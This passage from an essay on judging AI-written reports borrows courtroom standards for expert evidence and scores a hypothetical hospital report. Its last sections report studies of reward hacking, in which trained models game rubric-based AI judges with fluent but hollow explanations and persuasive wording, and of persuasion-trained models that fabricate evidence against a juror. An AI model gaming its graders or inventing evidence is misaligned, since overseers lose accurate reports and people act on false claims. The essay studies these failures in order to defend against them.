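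The directions also list five flaws for courts to look for, including unjustifiable assumptions, flawed data and conclusions that the expert has not properly reached. The *Fourth Amendment to the Criminal Practice Directions 2023* (2025) extended one of the five to cover methods that a professional body or regulator has warned about. A grader could similarly check whether a journal has retracted any study that the report relies on.

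The murder trial of Sally Clark, years before the current directions, shows why an expert should have to explain an inference. After Clark's two baby sons died, a prominent pediatrician testified that the chance of two sudden infant deaths in one family was 1 in 73 million. That is about 1 in 8,500 multiplied by itself, a calculation that is correct only if the two deaths are independent. But siblings share genes and a home, so one death may make a second more likely. If the risk after a first death were 1 in 100, the chance of two would be 1 in 850,000. Even the right figure would not be the probability that Clark was innocent, because two murders in one family are also very rare.

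The jury convicted Clark in 1999, and the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2003 after undisclosed medical evidence emerged. An expert required to say how safe the inference was would have had to defend the assumption that the two deaths were independent.

People may not apply a checklist strictly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended in 2011 that similar factors become legal preconditions for admitting expert evidence, but according to *Explaining and Trusting Expert Evidence*, courts are only "encouraged" to consider them. Alghrani and Bennett, in *Expert Evidence in Criminal Law*, argue that English courts still tend to defer to experts' qualifications and seldom examine their methods closely. Graders might make a similar mistake by trusting a report because it comes from a well-known AI system.

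### Two proposals from 2026

Faegre Drinker's *Treat Your AI Like an Opposing Expert* (2026) advises lawyers to evaluate AI output as they would the other side's expert under Rule 702. The law firm quotes an appeals court's remark that an expert can't "waltz into the courtroom and render opinions" without a foundation, and repeats *Joiner*'s warning about *ipse dixit*, an assertion supported only by the expert's word.

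Lawyers read an opposing expert's report looking for the weak step, which is also a good way to read an AI report. This is harder with an AI report because a lawyer wants the opposing expert to be wrong but usually hopes the AI is right, since that saves work. Lawyers also often have their own expert to explain what the other side's expert missed. Reading an AI report this way would be easier for someone who had not requested the report.

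Afroze, in *Governing Algorithmic Evidence*, a paper for a 2026 workshop on evidence in law enforcement, goes into much more detail. Afroze proposes a Forensic AI Evidence Standard (FAES) with four parts:

- **Disclosure.** The party offering AI evidence describes the system, its known failures and its exact version, and gives separate error rates for different groups of people and conditions.
- **Audit trail.** A time-stamped log records each step from the raw input to the output.
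- **Attestation.** A named expert signs a statement that the system was working within its tested range, that nobody ignored any warning signs and that the expert has independently assessed the output. The expert also accepts legal responsibility for the claim.
- **Mutual recognition.** US courts would presume that a system certified under the EU's AI Act is reliable unless the other side showed otherwise, and Europe would do the same for US certificates if such a scheme existed.

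A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so for generative AI Afroze also requires the log to include the full prompt, the model version, the settings that control randomness and the exact output. Under the same rule, if nobody can reproduce the output, investigators may use it as a lead, but a court should not admit it as substantive evidence without independent corroboration.

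FAES would have helped in several of the AI cases. The witness in *Weber* couldn't remember his prompt, so he could not have produced the log. The *Celsius* expert could not honestly have signed the attestation. 3M's expert would have had to disclose the instruction to show "0% at fault" without a discovery fight.

But no part of FAES directly tests whether a conclusion follows from its evidence. The closest part is the attestation, in which the expert assesses the output's reliability, but Afroze does not say how to do that for an argument. The hospital report could have a perfect log and be reproducible word for word, and still apply a software firm's result to a ward. FAES covers how the output was produced, so the six-item rubric complements it by covering whether the conclusion is justified.

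Afroze also points out that a weak figure can have a large influence even when people describe it as "only one factor" in a decision, because they tend to adjust their own estimates toward any number they have seen. The hospital's managers might say they were treating the 8% as a rough guide and then write it into next year's budget.

### Scoring the hospital report

This table scores the original prediction beside the cautious version, which proposes only a trial with comparison wards:

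| Item | "Will raise output by 8%" | "Might be worth a trial" | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source fidelity | 2 | 2 | All three sources say what the report claims |
| Sufficiency | 1 | 2 | Volunteer firms and the lack of a comparison ward weaken a forecast, but a trial needs less evidence |
| Fit | 0 | 1 | The 8% comes only from software firms, while the busier ward is some reason to test the idea in this hospital |
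| Stated warrant | 0 | 2 | The forecast gives no reason why wards would respond like software firms, but everyone accepts that a promising result can justify a trial |
| Alternatives addressed | 0 | 1 | Comparison wards would allow for winter, but neither version considers gaps in night cover |
| Strength of the conclusion | 0 | 2 | "Will" and "8%" go far beyond the evidence, while "might" does not |
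| Total | 3 of 12 | 10 of 12 | |

Both versions use the same evidence, so the whole difference comes from their conclusions. The cautious version's 1 for fit is the most debatable score. A strict grader might give it 0 because nearly all the evidence still comes from software firms, and a lenient one might give it 2 because the trial is meant to test whether the result carries over.

### Why an average hides the failure

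Suppose a longer hospital report makes ten accurate, well-supported claims about four-day weeks and then predicts the 8% rise. If every claim counts equally, the report scores 10/11, or 91%, even though the prediction is the only claim the managers will act on and it lacks proper support. Ten more such accurate claims would raise the score to 20/21, or 95%, without making the prediction more reliable.

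Adding up the six items for the conclusion alone reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A report that got 0 on fit and 2 on everything else would still score 10 of 12, the same as the cautious version, which has no zeros.

A better rule gives the report the score of the weakest step its conclusion depends on. The longer report would then get 0, however many facts it added. A grader can test whether the conclusion depends on a step by crossing the step out and checking whether the conclusion still follows. Rule 702 treats its four requirements similarly.

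The weakest-step rule works badly when several independent lines of evidence support the same conclusion. If the hospital report cited three good trials in similar hospitals and one poor survey, the trials would support its conclusion without the survey, so the survey shouldn't affect the score. A careless grader who counted the survey as a step would give the report a lower score than if the author had left it out.

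Scoring each line separately and keeping the best score would fix that, but it would treat three equally strong trials as no more convincing than one. Suppose each trial's result is three times as likely if the shorter week works as if it doesn't. If the odds start even, one trial raises the probability that it works to 75%. Three independent trials raise the odds to 27 to 1, or about 96%.

A grader can avoid both this mistake and the trial judge's in *Milward* by treating the parallel lines of evidence as one step and asking whether they are together enough to support the conclusion. The lines must not share a flaw, such as coming only from hospitals that volunteered.

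The rule can also be too lenient, because it doesn't account for how small doubts add up. If a conclusion needs five independent steps and each is 90% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is only about 59%.

It also makes grading mistakes more serious. If a grader wrongly gives 0 to a sound item 5% of the time, about 26% of good reports (1 − 0.95⁶) would get at least one false zero across six items and fail. Requiring a second grader to confirm every zero would reduce this to about 1.5% if the two made their mistakes independently. But if each grader notices a real fault 80% of the time, both will notice it only 64% of the time. One solution is to have the two graders discuss any zero that only one of them gave.

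### What a grader has to do without

Many of the faults in the table came to light because the other side had the money and the motive to look for them. Alghrani and Bennett report that when nobody offers competing expert evidence, courts and lawyers rarely examine the science behind an opinion unless it has an obvious flaw. The defense called no medical expert at the trial of Lucy Letby, a nurse convicted of murdering seven babies. Alghrani and Bennett argue that this left the jury without an alternative account of complex medical evidence. The Court of Appeal refused Letby permission to appeal, and a commission that reviews possible miscarriages of justice has since received an application in the case.

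The easiest substitute for an opponent is a second AI system told to attack the report. According to Sensei Enterprises' *AI and Expert Witnesses*, lawyers already rehearse cross-examination by giving a model an expert's report and asking for its weak points. A model told to find faults will probably find some in a sound report too, so a person still has to decide which objections matter. The second system should also search for its own sources, because the checking agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiment sometimes found the same planted document as the original agent.

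An AI report also has no witness whom lawyers can cross-examine. McLane Middleton's *Who Cross-Examines the Algorithm?* gives the example of a model that describes a contract term as "industry standard". If a human expert said this, opposing lawyers could ask how many such contracts the expert had read and which ones lacked the term. A user can ask the model the same questions, but its answers may not describe how it reached its conclusion.

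A model's backing down under questioning doesn't prove much either. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models were more easily persuaded by rebuttals that contained more reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was correct. Casual but assertive objections also changed many answers, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. A model might abandon a sound conclusion because the user seemed confident, whereas a good engineer would have defended a sound tyre inspection. The record of the agent's searches is better evidence than its answers under questioning, because the record shows what the agent read.

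In court, the side that offers the expert has the burden of proof. Nobody has that burden with an AI report, and a busy reader may accept whatever no one has disproved. An organization could reverse this by treating every conclusion as unsupported until someone has shown that it follows from the sources.

It would still have to decide how much support to demand. The courts' "more likely than not" is a sensible threshold when the two possible mistakes are equally costly. In general, acting on a conclusion makes sense when its probability of being right exceeds:

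cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly holding back)

If switching the whole hospital by mistake would do four times as much harm as missing out on a good change, the managers should want to be at least 80% sure the change is good. For a small trial, a mistake might do only a quarter as much harm as missing out, and 20% would be enough. The managers have to estimate these harms themselves, because the rubric only measures how well the evidence supports a conclusion.

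Finally, a judge has to give a yes-or-no answer because the ruling is meant to keep unreliable testimony from a jury. Kennedy couldn't come back with a more modest reading of the licenses. Whoever wrote an AI report can usually revise it, so a grader who finds an overstated conclusion can send the report back with the words to change. Scoring each item separately helps show the writer what to fix.

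### Sound inferences that look like gaps

A strict grader will sometimes reject a good idea because it is new. Blackmun recognized this risk in *Daubert* when he declined to make peer review decisive. In *Milward*, requiring a conclusive study would have ruled out any opinion that benzene can cause APL.

The danger is greatest for the warrant item, because a reason that people in a field take for granted scores 2 without any defense, while an unfamiliar reason needs one. This is reasonable for a hospital deciding on rotas, but less so for a research group that uses an agent to suggest hypotheses, where familiar reasoning may be of little use.

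When an expert's methods depart from established practice, the English checklist has the court ask whether the expert has properly explained why. A grader could adopt a similar compromise and give 1 to an unfamiliar warrant if the report openly identifies it as new and proposes a way to test it. The grader should then record the inference as untested, not as wrong.

A strict grader rejects more good ideas when good ideas are more common. Suppose 10 of 100 unusual inferences are sound, and a strict grader rejects half of the sound ones and 95% of the others. The grader accepts five sound inferences and about five unsound ones. A lenient grader who accepted everything would keep all 10 sound inferences but also accept 90 unsound ones. A research group that can test ideas cheaply might prefer the lenient grader, but a hospital should prefer the strict one.

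### Training a model against the rubric

A rubric that works on today's reports may stop working once developers train models to score well on it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI judge's score as the sum of three things:

score = true quality + the judge's bias + noise

Training reinforces whatever raises the score. If the judge gives higher scores to confident explanations, a model can learn to write more of them while the true quality stays the same or falls. Researchers call this reward hacking.

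Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and science questions, with rewards based on rubrics. They compared the training judge's verdicts with those of three stronger models. The share of newly earned credits that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions with a weak training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

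Of the wrongly awarded credits, 16.6% went to answers that made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualifier. In terms of the six items, the judges credited warrants and qualifiers that weren't there.

A better training judge didn't solve every problem. In the medical run with the strong training judge, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were partly to blame, because 90.2% of their weight was for rewarding an answer for containing something and only 8.6% was for penalizing faults. All these judges were AI models, so neither preference is certain to match doctors' preferences.

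The six items have the same weakness to some degree. A report earns 1 for any stated reason and 1 for mentioning alternatives, so a model could get both points with two fluent sentences. Giving 0 for an unsupported reason would stop that, but the model would then gain nothing by admitting its assumptions. The best compromise may be to give an unsupported reason 1 when people grade reports, because a stated assumption is easy to check, and 0 during training.

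A plausible explanation can also make a judge more likely to accept an answer, whether or not the answer is correct. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 AI judges whether answers to questions about images were correct. The judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they saw only the answers, but 29.7% when each came with an ordinary explanation. Deliberately persuasive arguments misled them no more than ordinary explanations did. The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, so the explanations mainly made them more accepting and did not clearly change how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception and rejected slightly more wrong answers when it saw explanations.

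Explanations attached to the wrong question made the judges more suspicious, which suggests that an explanation persuades judges only when it supports the particular answer. A model trained on the warrant item would learn to write that kind of explanation. Having judges work out their own answer first gave only limited and inconsistent protection. These judges assessed images rather than reports, but a grader can check an image against an explanation fairly directly, so explanations may be no less persuasive for long arguments.

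Wording can change an AI judge's score even when the content stays the same. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive phrases to solutions of math problems, and all four AI judges in the main comparison gave higher scores. Appeals to consistency raised scores in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, while appeals to pity did so in only seven.

Models trained to persuade may also start to invent evidence. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small models play the prosecutor in historical London trials, each with a fixed list of evidence, and rewarded them for making an AI juror more confident of guilt. After training, the models fabricated more than six claims per trial against a stubborn juror, up from about one. Sometimes they didn't recognize their own fabrications as false, so asking them to be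 honest would not have been enough. The best remedy combined guidance on acceptable strategies and a few clean examples with penalties for misconduct.

For the six items, the equivalent penalty would come from source fidelity. A model that invents a study to support its warrant should lose more points there than it gains on the warrant item, but only will if the judge looks up the study. The warrant item is therefore safest when it requires a citation for the reason and the judge checks it.

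Developers can also change the rubric during training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that a model couldn't rely on the same trick every time. On science questions, their largest model's score from a stronger judge fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. The training judge's scores would not have revealed the problem, because in a medical run they kept rising after the stronger judge's scores had peaked.

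*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before anyone trains on it. An obvious defect to repair would be the point given for an unsupported reason. But developers can only repair defects they know about, and training may reveal new ones. It is probably safest to keep a set of reports out of training and have experts grade them without the rubric. If the AI judge's scores rise while the experts' grades don't, the model is learning to raise its scores without writing better reports.
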